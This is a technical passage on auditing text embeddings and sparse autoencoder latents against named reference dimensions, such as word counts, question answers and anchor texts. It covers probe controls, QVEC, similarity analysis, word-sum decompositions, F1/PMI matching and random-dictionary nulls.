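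*SPLADE* (Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant, 2021) gives the term weights its model produced for a short page about correcting bow legs. *Bow* gets 2.56 and *legs* 1.18. The model also gives 1.62 to *leg* and 0.35 to *treatment*, which are relevant but aren't on the page. *Arrow* gets 0.7, although it relates to a different meaning of *bow*. Across 10,000 documents, the model dropped an average of 20 terms per document and added 32. A nonzero weight on *bridge* therefore doesn't mean that the text contains *bridge*.

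It may not even mean that the text has anything to do with bridges. *Wacky Weights in Learned Sparse Representations* (2021) noted that SPLADE adds sensible terms such as *hormone* and *definition* to a query about the androgen receptor, but also gives substantial weight to a comma. Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff (2026) measured this effect in *Understanding Wacky Weights*. They call a word wacky if SPLADE adds it to a text but it has little TF-IDF importance in the documents that the text retrieves. The wackiest items for one version included the names *edmund*, *janet* and *mira*. In an informal check, *Pedro* seemed to encode concepts related to Latin America. When they trained the same architecture on a different set of questions, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic characters topped the list instead.

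These weights can be useful. On the collection SPLADE-v3 was trained for, removing many of its wackiest words hurt search more than removing random added words. The earlier SPLADE-v2 showed no such difference. Polyakov and colleagues also found more wacky words in models with about 50,000 vocabulary items than in those with 30,000. But the models with larger vocabularies started from different pretrained networks, so vocabulary size may not be the whole cause.

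The training objective probably explains this, because nothing in it ties the weight on *Pedro* to Pedro. *The Role of Vocabularies in Learning Sparse Representations for Ranking* (2025) reports that a larger vocabulary retrieved better than plain SPLADE even with random starting weights, and better still with pretrained ones. It conjectures that training gradually turns any vocabulary into a latent one for ranking. If that is right, the labels on SPLADE's positions don't fix what the positions mean. An audit needs a reference whose meanings are fixed in advance, so SPLADE would be better as something to audit than as the reference.

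### Questions and anchor texts

A question-based embedding has one position per yes/no question, such as "Does the input mention time?" Benara and colleagues had a language model write the questions and other language models answer them for each text. Questions can cover properties that no word list captures. In one listener, 29 questions predicted brain activity slightly better than all 985 features of Eng1000 (a correlation of 0.122 against 0.118).

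The answers are sometimes wrong, though. In a test on 54 classification datasets, the language models did worst on "Is the input about math research?", where their accuracy was close to 50%. The texts for which the correct answer was no came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models answered yes for most of them. In practice, that dimension measured something like "contains formulas and statistics" rather than math research.

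Cost is the other difficulty. In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated that asking GPT-4o-mini 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million passages would cost $244,551. They reduced this to $41 by having the language model answer the questions for a sample of texts and training a small classifier for each question on those answers. The classifiers reproduce the language model's answers with 96% accuracy, but if nine answers in ten were no, a classifier that always answered no would already reach 90%.

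Sun and colleagues' classifiers predict the answer to each question from a frozen encoder's dense embedding, not from the text itself. The questions also depend on dense embeddings, because the method first groups texts by embedding and then asks a language model for questions that separate each group from its neighbours. For a group with whales and dolphins, a good question is whether the animal uses echolocation, because asking whether it lives in water would not exclude sharks and asking whether it is a mammal would not exclude giraffes.

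In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) built on this method and arranged the questions from general to specific. Going from 3,462 questions to 13,914 improved performance only slightly. With only a small number of questions, general ones tended to do better than randomly selected specific ones. Their classifiers output a probability, and performance peaked when anything above 0.3 counted as a yes. With a threshold this low, a person may well disagree with some of the answers.

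*LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) replaces questions with example texts, called anchors. It uses up to 500 anchors from a corpus of 6.8 million sentences, chosen so that their dense embeddings are far apart. Each position in a text's vector holds the cosine between the text's dense embedding and an anchor's. A paper title about recognising names in text scored 0.76 with an anchor on the same subject and 0.38 with one about a slot antenna. These scores evidently don't measure how much of the title is about each anchor's subject. A reader can look at the anchors but has to work out what a text has in common with each one.

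Wang and colleagues compared these representations on three kinds of task. The similarity column gives the rank correlation with human ratings of sentence pairs, the search column measures the quality of the top ten results, and the clustering column measures agreement with known groups. A perfect score in each column is 100. This version of LDIR computes its values from AngIE, a dense encoder.

| Representation | Positions | Similarity | Search | Clustering |
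|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.2 | 24.0 | 10.6 |
| BM25 | – | – | 43.2 | – |
| Questions from Benara and colleagues | 10,654 | 65.2 | 17.2 | 29.0 |
| Questions from Sun and colleagues | 9,614 | 77.6 | 30.0 | 35.5 |
| LDIR | 500 | 82.8 | 46.7 | 38.7 |
| AngIE (dense) | 1,024 | 85.9 | 56.2 | 42.1 |

Plain word counts come last on similarity and clustering. In search, they beat the first set of questions, and BM25 beats both sets by a wide margin. On a collection of scientific claims, plain word counts score 47.4 and the better set of questions scores 32.8, presumably because exact technical terms matter there.

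The counts are also much easier to read. Two similar sentences shared an average of 6 words, compared with 449 yes answers on the questions from Sun and colleagues and 1,467 on those from Benara and colleagues. Converting LDIR's values to ones and zeros brought its overlap to 14 anchors and its similarity score to 75.9.

### Why an encoder makes a weaker check

A high score in that table doesn't make a representation a better reference for an audit. LDIR scores well almost entirely because of its encoder, AngIE, which measures how related each text is to the anchors. When Wang and colleagues kept the anchors but measured relatedness by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other, the similarity score fell from 82.8 to 18.0. A measure of surface overlap gave 22.3.

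If we audit AngIE using LDIR as the reference, each LDIR value is the cosine between AngIE's embedding and a fixed vector, so it is a weighted sum of the positions of the length-normalised embedding. A linear probe can therefore recover every dimension perfectly, even if AngIE's embeddings are meaningless. The same problem affects questions whose answers come from classifiers built on the encoder being audited. If the embedding predicted those answers with 96% accuracy, that would only show that the probe had recovered the classifier.

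Using a different encoder for the reference removes this guarantee, but two encoders with similar training may still make the same mistakes. If both place an article on dental bridges near articles on civil engineering, the classifier's output for "Is this about infrastructure?" will be yes, the audited embedding will match it, and the audit will count the shared error as a success. Language models that read the text directly, as in the original method of Benara and colleagues, are a better check because their answers aren't computed from an embedding. They may still share biases with the audited model, especially if one was built from the other.

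Word counts can also be wrong about meaning, since the dental article does contain *bridge*. But anyone can confirm that with a text search, and the result doesn't depend on the encoder. Counts aren't entirely independent of the audited model, which was probably trained on Wikipedia, and PPMI tables are closely related to some learned word vectors. However, counting doesn't pass the text through a similar network before the comparison. It is therefore reasonable to use questions to suggest what an embedding might encode, and then use counts to test the suggestion on new passages. This approach follows from how the two kinds of reference work, but no published study has tested it.

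### Preparing the counts

Even with the kind of reference settled, several routine decisions can change the result.

**Rare words and vocabulary size.** Suppose a collection has 10,000 passages and 100,000 names or numbers that each occur in only one passage, an average of ten per passage. A latent that is active on only one passage would perfectly match about ten names or numbers, and none of these matches would be evidence of what the latent encodes. Requiring every word to occur in at least five passages makes a perfect match by luck very unlikely, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five passages from 10,000. Misleading matches are still possible, because the names in a single news story tend to occur in the same passages.

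**Common words.** Removing words like *the* eliminates the spurious 0.22 in the first example, but typical lists of words to remove also include *not*. Sun and colleagues give the example "Most people in the world like Apple" and its opposite, which adds *do not* before *like*. With all words included, the cosine of the two sentences is 7/√(7 × 9) = 0.88. After removal, both become *people*, *world*, *like*, *apple*, and the cosine is 1. An audit using such a list couldn't test whether an embedding encodes negation. TF-IDF weighting is safer because it gives common words less weight but keeps any that are missing from some documents.

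**Stemming.** A stemmer cuts words to a shared root. The widely used Porter stemmer turns both *engineers* and *engineering* into *engin*, which raises the word-count cosine of the two paraphrases from 0 to 1/√(3 × 4) = 0.29. It also turns *engine* into *engin*, so a text about car engines now shares a stem with the bridge paraphrases. Stemmed counts can't show whether an embedding distinguishes singular from plural, or present from past. For an audit, it makes sense to run both stemmed and unstemmed counts and see which a latent matches better.

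**Document length.** A word that makes up 1% of all text has about a 10% chance of appearing in a 10-word passage and an 87% chance in a 200-word passage. Any latent active on long passages will therefore appear to match hundreds of common words. One can compare passages of similar length, or include length as a named dimension and check whether it matches the latent better than the words do.

Whether to use binary or weighted counts depends on the purpose of the audit. Ones and zeros are enough to test whether an embedding encodes the presence of *bridge*. To test whether shared words explain a similarity score, the counts need sensible weights, or the embedding will beat a baseline that is weaker than it needs to be. In the search test by Benara and colleagues, plain word counts scored 0.37 and BM25 scored 0.77 with the same 27,677 words, a much larger difference than word pairs made. BM25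 changes the treatment of rare words, repetition and length all at once, so the test doesn't show which change raised the score.

A passage's reference vector depends on the corpus used to compute the weights, while its embedding stays the same. The IDF of *bridge* might be 4.6 in general news but 0.7 in an archive of civil engineering reports, where half of the documents might contain the word. For word and string counts, the simplest solution is to compute the weights on the collection under audit. PPMI and ESA need far more text than most audits have, so they usually rely on an outside corpus, and the resulting vectors reflect how words are used there.

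## Testing a whole embedding against named vectors

Before decomposing an embedding with a sparse autoencoder, we can check whether it contains the information in the count vectors. We can predict the counts from the embedding, match up the positions of the two vectors, compare which texts are similar under each, or rewrite the embedding as a sum of words. These methods and their pitfalls still apply to current models, but the scores from most published tests don't, because those tests used word vectors or sentence encoders that are now years out of date.

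### Predicting words from the embedding

A probe is a simple model that someone trains to predict a known property from a vector. For the named dimension "contains *bridge*", it works like this:

1. Embed a collection of passages and record which ones contain the word.
2. Train a linear model on some of the passages to predict the answer from the embedding.
3. Score the model on the other passages.

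Accuracy is a bad measure for rare words, because always answering no would be right for almost every passage. The AUROC is a better choice. It is the probability that a random passage with the word gets a higher score than a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) used a single probe for all words. It took a sentence's vector and a word's vector and predicted whether the word was in the sentence. They compared averaged word2vec vectors with the output of LSTMs (networks that read a sentence word by word) trained to reproduce the sentence. At 100 and 300 dimensions, the probe was much more accurate with the averaged vectors.

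The word-order test by Adi and colleagues shows how a probe can score well without using the embedding. The probe had to predict which of two words came first, and it reached 70% accuracy with averaged word vectors, even though averaging discards the order. When they removed the sentence vector and left only the two word vectors, accuracy fell by only about 3 points. The probe had learned which English words usually come before others.

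Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, made the word test harder. They chose 1,000 words of medium frequency and collected sentences containing exactly one of them, and the probe had to identify the word from the sentence vector alone. The table gives accuracy on this task and two others, recognising the tense of the main verb and detecting whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. Chance accuracy is under 1% on the word task and 50% on the other two. The last five rows all use the same type of network, with the same pretrained word vectors as input.

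| Representation | Which word | Tense | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF word counts | 97.8 | 77.7 | 49.5 |
| Averaged word vectors | 91.6 | 89.1 | 50.8 |
| Encoder, untrained | 88.8 | 89.2 | 70.6 |
| Encoder trained to judge whether sentences contradict | 87.3 | 86.7 | 65.1 |
| Encoder trained to translate into French | 58.3 | 89.5 | 73.7 |
| Encoder trained to reproduce the sentence | 17.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
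| Encoder trained to parse the sentence | 10.3 | 90.9 | 82.1 |

No trained encoder matched the plain average on word content. The untrained network, which passes the word vectors through random weights, also beat every trained encoder. A score of 87% therefore doesn't show that training taught the encoder to record words, which is a good reason to run the untrained model as a null comparison.

The 17.5% is odd, because that encoder was trained to preserve the sentence well enough to reproduce it. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the words may be in the vector in a form that their probe couldn't easily read. A low score therefore means that this kind of probe, with this much training data, didn't find the information. Information this hard to extract may not help a search engine that compares embeddings by cosine much anyway.

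### Controls for a probe

A high score can also mislead, because a flexible probe may learn much of the task itself instead of relying on what the embedding encodes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this effect in probes that predicted parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred, so *bridge* might be an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

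| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes perform about equally well on the real task. The probe with the large hidden layer scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe, but it can memorise almost anything, so a linear probe is the better default.

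Selectivity also depends on the vectors. The same linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang think that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which makes memorising easier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its own probe scored 74% on a control task with random labels and would have counted as the least selective of those compared, which contradicted the paper's other evidence. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores probes by description length, roughly the number of bits needed to send the labels to somebody who already has the vectors. It reports that this avoids the tuning that selectivity requires.

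An audit of word content can't use the original control task unchanged, because the probe is supposed to recognise words. Giving each passage a random label doesn't help either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview, describes control tasks as random labels for inputs, but the labels must also follow a rule that holds in the test data. Without such a rule, every probe scores at chance on new passages, however well it memorises.

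For a category such as "mentions a structure" (*bridge*, *viaduct*, *tower*), a suitable control is a group of unrelated words with similar frequencies. If a probe detects "contains *bishop*, *lemon* or *tariff*" just as well, the embedding may encode the individual words without encoding the category. A stricter test is to train the probe on passages with *bridge* or *viaduct* and test it on passages whose only structure is a *tower*, where memorising the training words does not help. None of these studies tried the unrelated-word control on text embeddings.

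Conneau and colleagues split the data for their tense task so that no main verb form appeared in both training and test sentences. TF-IDF counts still reached 77.7% accuracy, because the other verbs usually indicate the tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most of the sentence's verbs. So 77.7% is a more useful baseline for the encoders than chance (50%), and an encoder at 89% beats the counts by about 11 points.

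*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether patching in a given state will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the true labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another.

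For text embeddings, the likely shortcut is subject matter. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 passages are about transport, and that *bridge* appears in 200 of these but only 10 of the others. A probe for *bridge* that detects only transport gets an AUROC of 0.79. Shuffling the labels across the whole collection gives a control score of 0.5, so the probe appears to detect the word itself. If the labels are instead shuffled within each subject, the control score is also about 0.79, so the probe's score is no longer evidence that it detects the word. The same approach works for passage length.

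### Aligning positions with categories

A probe tests one named dimension at a time. *Evaluation of Word Vector Representations by Subspace Alignment* (Tsvetkov, Faruqui and colleagues, 2015) introduced QVEC, which compares all the positions of a word embedding with a table of named properties. The table comes from SemCor, a collection of sense-tagged text, and covers 4,199 words and 41 broad categories. *Duck* gets 0.31 for animal and 0.69 for motion because those are the proportions of its occurrences with each sense.

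Let x<sub>i</sub> be the list of values at embedding position *i* for all the words, and s<sub>j</sub> the list for category *j*. QVEC is

$$\max_{A}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{j} r(x_i,s_j)\,a_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_j a_{ij}\le 1$$

where *r* is the correlation and a<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if position *i* is matched to category *j* and 0 otherwise. Each position can have at most one category, but several positions can share one. The best alignment therefore matches every position to the category it correlates with most, and QVEC adds up those correlations.

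This has two faults, which Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer (2016) point out in *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations*. One is that the score depends on the arbitrary choice of axes. Take two uncorrelated categories and an embedding with two positions that match them perfectly. QVEC is 1 + 1 = 2. Now rotate the embedding by 45 degrees, so that the positions become

$$y_1=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad y_2=\frac{x_2-x_1}{\sqrt2}$$

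Each new position correlates at 0.71 with its best-matching category, and the QVEC score falls to 1.41. But the cosines between words don't change, and neither does the information a linear probe could find.

The other fault is that the score grows with the number of positions. Including every position twice would double it without adding information. Positions filled with random numbers also raise the score. With 4,199 words and 41 roughly independent categories, a random position has a best correlation of about 0.03, so 300 of them would give a QVEC of about 10.

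The revised version, QVEC-CCA, uses canonical correlation analysis. It looks for one weighted combination of embedding positions and one weighted combination of categories that correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\max_{v,w}\ r(X^{\top}v,\ S^{\top}w)$$

Here X and S hold the embeddings and the categories, with one column per word. Rotating the embedding replaces X with RX. The weights Rv then give the same combination as v did before the rotation, because (RX)ᵀRv = XᵀRᵀRv = Xᵀv. So the maximum can't change, and in the example above it is 1 before and after the rotation. The score also can't exceed 1, however many positions there are.

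Tsvetkov and colleagues tested both versions by measuring how well each score predicted the performance of 21 sets of word vectors on other tasks. The table gives the correlations. For the last two tasks, the named properties were parts of speech. MEN is a standard set of human similarity ratings.

| Score | Newsgroup topics | Metaphor | Sentiment | Part-of-speech tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
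| MEN | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.55 | −0.32 | 0.51 |
| QVEC | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| QVEC-CCA | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

The correlations for metaphor and sentiment are strong. But with only 21 sets of vectors, a correlation needs to be above about 0.43 to be distinguishable from zero, so the 0.23 for tagging is very weak evidence, and neither version is clearly better. *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019) argues that agreement with hand-made vectors is a poor indicator of performance on other tasks. An audit doesn't have to settle this, because it uses the alignment to find out what a vector contains, not to rank models.

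For that purpose, the main problem with QVEC-CCA is overfitting. It can choose 300 weights on one side and 41 on the other. By a standard result on random matrices, random 300-dimensional vectors would score about 0.36 on 4,199 words and about 0.71 on 1,000. The correlation should therefore be measured on words that were not used to choose the weights. The problem gets worse for text embeddings, where passages replace words and TF-IDF weights replace categories. If the vocabulary has more words than there are passages, some combination of TF-IDF weights can match any list of numbers, so the score is 1 whatever the embedding contains. The score also reflects only the best combination, so it can be high even if the embedding ignores most of the categories.

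### Comparing which texts are similar

Another way around the choice of axes is to ignore positions and compare similarities. This is called representational similarity analysis:

1. Compute the cosine between every pair of passages, once with the embeddings and once with the count vectors.
2. Rank the pairs by each set of cosines and correlate the two rankings.
3. Shuffle the passages in one of the sets, recompute the correlation, and repeat many times to see what chance gives.

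Shuffling whole passages matters because the pairs aren't independent. A thousand passages make 499,500 pairs, and nearly any correlation would be significant under a standard test that treated those pairs as independent observations.

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used this kind of analysis with both PPMI vectors and dense ones. They took 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", each with at least 100 endings from human participants, and compared these endings with those predicted by Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text. For the PPMI vectors, they counted two words as co-occurring if both were among the top 40 endings of the same sentence. For the dense vectors, they used the largest model in the study to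 compute an embedding of each word in every sentence it completed, then averaged that word's embeddings.

The comparison was between people and models within each kind of space, and they didn't correlate the PPMI space with the dense one. They did list the nearest neighbours of *bee* in both:

| Source of the endings | Neighbours by PPMI | Neighbours by averaged embedding |
|---|---|---|
| People | fly, ant, mosquito, insect, butterfly | moth, mosquito, spider, bug, bird |
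| Pythia, 160 million parameters | mosquito, sting, snake, spider, bug | moth, insect, bug, spider, mouse |

An audit would compare the two columns in the same row. In the first row, the lists share only *mosquito*, one of nine different words. The embedding lists for people and for Pythia share three of seven different words, but the same network computed both lists, so some of that agreement comes from the network and not from the endings. One word is only an illustration.

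Across all words, similarity between people and models in the PPMI space generally increased with model size. In the dense space, size made hardly any difference. On average, 48.7% of the 20 nearest neighbours overlapped for a model with 70 million parameters, and 49.8% for one with 2.8 billion. Jacobs and Grobol measured agreement differently in the two spaces, so we can't tell how much of this contrast is due to the vectors.

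They also found that larger models follow simple word statistics less closely. Between those two sizes, the correlation between a model's predictions and those of a model based on counts of five-word sequences fell from 0.57 to 0.44. This result is about next-word predictions, but it suggests that an audit shouldn't assume the fit with counts stays the same when a larger encoder replaces a smaller one.

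A high correlation between embedding and count similarities means the two kinds of vector arrange the passages similarly overall. It doesn't show which dimensions are responsible. If the passages cover a few distinct subjects, the correlation can be high even if the embedding encodes only the subject. Repeating the comparison within each subject would test this. One could also delete a group of named dimensions, such as all place names, and see how far the correlation falls. Both checks follow from the method, but the study by Jacobs and Grobol includes neither.

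### Writing the embedding as a sum of words

Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, makes the embedding itself readable by rewriting each word's vector as a sum of a few other words' vectors. The weights *z* minimise

$$\|x-zB\|^2+\alpha\|z\|_1$$

where *x* is the original vector and B contains the vectors of 3,000 common words. The first term is the reconstruction loss, and a larger α in the second pushes more of the weights to zero. *Churchill* comes out as 0.84 × *wartime* + 0.40 × *quotation* + 0.36 × *statesman*, followed by smaller terms, including 0.017 × *pint*. There are also 11 extra vectors for grammar, which handle things like plurals and capital letters.

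This resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that each direction has a name before the fitting starts. The autoencoder in *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) learned 1,000 sparse dimensions from word vectors, and a reader has to infer what each one means from its highest-scoring words.

The table shows what the reconstruction loses. It gives accuracy for the original vectors and for the vectors rebuilt from the sums.

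| Vectors | Average terms per sum | Analogies | Film review sentiment | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 88% | 85.4% | 84.2% |
| Rebuilt, α = 0.1 | 127 | 83% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Rebuilt, α = 0.35 | 20 | 33% | 83.0% | 75.8% |

Sums of 20 terms are short enough to read and keep most of the information a sentiment classifier uses, but they lose most of the relations between words, so whether they describe the embedding fairly depends on the use. Classifiers given the weights *z* instead of the rebuilt vectors did better than those given the original vectors in three of the four cases. The weights can't contain more information than the originals, because they are computed from them. A likely reason for the improvement is that a linear classifier has about 3,000 inputs instead of 300.

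The dimensions' names need checking too. Templeton showed people four words that scored highly on a dimension and one that didn't, and asked them to pick the odd one out. They were right 80% of the time, and 84% when they also saw the dimension's name, so the names help a little. But the words that score highest on the dimension named *shall* are *henceforth*, *herein* and *hereafter*, and that dimension seems to represent a formal tone.

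Twenty directions chosen from 3,000 random ones can account for about 60% of the squared length of any vector in a 300-dimensional space. The best single direction accounts for about 4.6%, and choosing 20 in succession leaves about 0.954²⁰ = 39% unexplained. A sum of words is informative only to the extent that it accounts for more than random directions do. The sums also aren't unique, and Templeton notes that similar vectors can get very different ones, so a word's absence from a sum is weak evidence that its meaning is absent from the embedding.

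To apply this to passages, one could embed each of the 3,000 words on its own with the text encoder and use the results as B. Single words are unusual inputs for a model trained on passages, so the method needs a test with a known answer. We can test it on passage vectors made by averaging word vectors, because we know which words went into each average and can check whether the method recovers them.

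A simpler method is to project the embedding onto the vocabulary. A language model's output layer has one vector per token, and the dot product of that vector with the model's internal vector gives the token's score. If the text encoder is built from such a model, one can feed the text embedding into this layer and list the highest-scoring tokens. Ram and colleagues (2022) applied this method to embeddings from search models. Nie and colleagues later reported that text embeddings from large language models align with key tokens of the input text.

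The list is easier to get than a sparse sum, but its scores don't add up to the original vector. The method scores each token separately, so *bridge*, *bridges* and *viaduct* can all score highly because of the same part of the embedding. As with SPLADE, a listed word may not be in the text. An auditor can measure this by checking how many of the top ten tokens are among the passage's top TF-IDF words, then repeating the check with the words of another passage on the same subject. The method also requires access to the output layer, which a company that only sells embeddings may not provide.

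### Checking what the counts leave unexplained

All of these tests look for agreement between embeddings and counts. To find where they differ, one can reverse the probe and predict the embedding from the counts:

1. Split the passages into a training set and a test set.
2. On the training set, fit a linear model that predicts the embedding *e* from the passage's count vector *c*, with a penalty on large weights: ê = Wc + b.
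3. On the test set, compute the share of the variance explained, where ē is the mean embedding:
$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum\|e-\hat e\|^2}{\sum\|e-\bar e\|^2}$$
4. Keep the residual *e* − ê for each test passage and examine it.

Rotating the embeddings doesn't change R², because a rotation preserves the lengths of all these differences. Two tests calibrate R². Pairing each passage with another passage's counts should give an R² of about zero. Replacing the embeddings with averaged word vectors should give an R² close to 1 if the counts are divided by passage length and there is enough training data. This is because averaged word vectors are an exact linear function of the word proportions.

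None of the studies discussed above reports this check for text embeddings. The closest is the reconstruction in *Word Equations*, which predicts word vectors from other word vectors rather than from counts. The residual left by its 20-term sums mattered little for sentiment but a great deal for analogies, so a residual can't be assumed to be unimportant.

A high R² would show that words predict most of the variation between embeddings, but the rest could still be important. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same word counts and therefore the same ê, so any difference between their embeddings is entirely in the residuals. If the two embeddings have length 1 and a cosine of 0.98, the squared distance between them is only 0.04. This difference would hardly affect R² over a varied collection, even though it would contain everything the embeddings encode about who bit whom.

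A low R² has several possible causes. The embedding may encode things that word counts miss, or it may encode words in a way that a linear model can't predict. The vocabulary may be too small, or there may be too few passages to estimate thousands of weights well. If adding training passages still raises R², part of the residual is estimation error.

The residuals are more informative than the score. A researcher can list the pairs of passages with the most similar residuals and look for what they have in common, such as a question format, a sarcastic tone or the same event in different words. These pairs should be less dominated by shared vocabulary than the usual nearest neighbours, because the fitted model has already accounted for the words as far as it can. Any pattern the researcher notices is a guess until a probe tests it on the residuals of new passages. Sentence pairs with the same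 words in a different order make a good first test, because any probe that tells them apart must be using something that word counts don't contain.

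## Matching single latents to named dimensions

Tests on a whole embedding can show that it encodes *bridge*, but not which part of it does. The latents of a sparse autoencoder are natural candidates. If one latent is active on the passages that contain *bridge* and on few others, we can reasonably name it after the word. We can find such pairs of latents and words mostly by counting, but there are so many possible pairs that some will match well by chance.

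### Scoring a latent against a word

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run every passage through the encoder and the autoencoder, and record which latents are active. The result is a table A of ones and zeros, with a row for each passage and a column for each latent.
2. Record which words each passage contains in a second table B, with the same rows and a column for each word.
3. Compute AᵀB. Each cell of this product is the number of passages in which a given latent is active and a given word occurs.
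4. Turn the overlaps into scores and keep the best word for each latent.
5. Compare the best scores with those from a null comparison.

Take an invented collection of 10,000 passages. A latent is active in 150 of them, *bridge* occurs in 120, and both are true of 108. Precision is the share of the latent's passages that contain the word, 108/150 = 0.72. Recall is the share of the word's passages in which the latent is active, 108/120 = 0.90. Their harmonic mean, F1, is

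$$F_1=\frac{2\times108}{150+120}=0.80$$

If the latent and the word were unrelated, we would expect 150 × 120 / 10,000 = 1.8 shared passages. The actual overlap is 60 times as large, so the PMI is log₂ 60 = 5.9.

It's worth computing both scores, because each fails where the other works. The table adds two more invented pairs from the same collection.

| Pair | Latent active | Word occurs | Both | Expected by chance | F1 | PMI |
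|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latent above and *bridge* | 150 | 120 | 108 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 5.9 |
| The same latent and *abutment* | 150 | 5 | 5 | 0.075 | 0.06 | 6.1 |
| An almost constant latent and *the* | 9,800 | 9,900 | 9,702 | 9,702 | 0.98 | 0 |

PMI ranks *abutment* above *bridge* as a name for the latent, although 145 of the latent's 150 passages don't contain the word *abutment*. The last pair has the highest F1 of the three, even though its overlap is exactly what would be expected by chance. Almost constant latents also occur in practice. Clavié and colleagues found a group of saturated latents at the top of their frequency distribution, which behave much like very common words. A sensible rule is to rank words by F1 and require the PMI to be well above zero.

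Some latents predict a property by being inactive. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer in each of many classification datasets. When the question was whether a historical figure was male, a top latent was active on references to women. Inactivity hardly matters for rare words, because nearly every latent is inactive whether or not the word appears. For a named dimension that applies to half of the passages, we should also score how well the dimension matches the passages where the latent is inactive.

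If the autoencoder works on token vectors, the latent's active tokens can be compared with the occurrences of *bridge*. This stricter comparison excludes passages that count toward the 108 even though *bridge* is in the first sentence and the latent is active only on *river* in the last. It needs some tolerance because *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that many latents are active on several tokens in a context, sometimes adjacent ones. A latent of a pooled embedding can only be compared by passage.

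### How well unrelated pairs can match

Matching an autoencoder's 32,768 latents against 30,000 words gives about 983 million pairs. If all the latents and words were independent and as frequent as those in the *bridge* example, the largest overlap in any pair would be about 14 passages, for an F1 of 0.10, so 0.80 can't plausibly be luck. But if they each occurred in only two passages, we would expect about 20 perfect matches by chance. The score that counts as surprising therefore depends on how often the latent and the word occur.

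A shuffled null controls for this. Shuffling the rows of A but not B keeps each latent as frequent as before but assigns its activations to the wrong passages. One then searches for the best word again, and repeats the shuffle and search perhaps a hundred times. A real match should beat nearly all of the best shuffled matches for latents of similar frequency. Each repetition should include the whole search, not only the score for *bridge*, because the real match was also picked from 30,000 words. For the same reason, one should pick the word using half of the passages and report its score on the other half.

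As with probes, a shuffle across the whole collection doesn't control for subject matter. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 passages are about transport, including all 120 that contain *bridge*. If a latent is active on 150 random transport passages, about 18 of them would contain *bridge*. Its F1 would be 0.13, higher than the best of 983 million independent pairs, even though the latent has no special connection to the word. Shuffling within subjects helps if we know which subject each passage is about.

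A random dictionary gives a null that doesn't need them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on a language model's internal vectors while keeping one part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. In the version most relevant here, the encoder is random and frozen, so training can change the score a latent needs to activate but not the direction it measures in the embedding space. In another version, the decoder's directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.

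These baselines did nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting known concepts from individual latents. They were slightly ahead on targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). Unlike the version with the frozen encoder, the version with the movable decoder is a weak null, and I think too weak to call random, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change.

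An auditor would train such a frozen-encoder version on the same embeddings, with the same number of latents and the same sparsity, and match its latents to words the same way. If 30% of the trained latents but only 3% of the frozen-encoder latents had an F1 above 0.5, most of the strong matches would be due to what the autoencoder learned. If the shares were 30% and 25%, the matches would mainly reflect how the embeddings are arranged. This use of the baseline follows from the method, but no published study has tested it.

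One can also randomise the encoder itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomised models' activations. In many settings, the latents got interpretability scores similar to those of latents from the trained models. The scores dropped to about chance only when each token received a new random vector every time it occurred. A network with random weights still gives a word such as *bridge* a fairly consistent vector, which seems to be enough for an autoencoder to find latents that activate on individual words.

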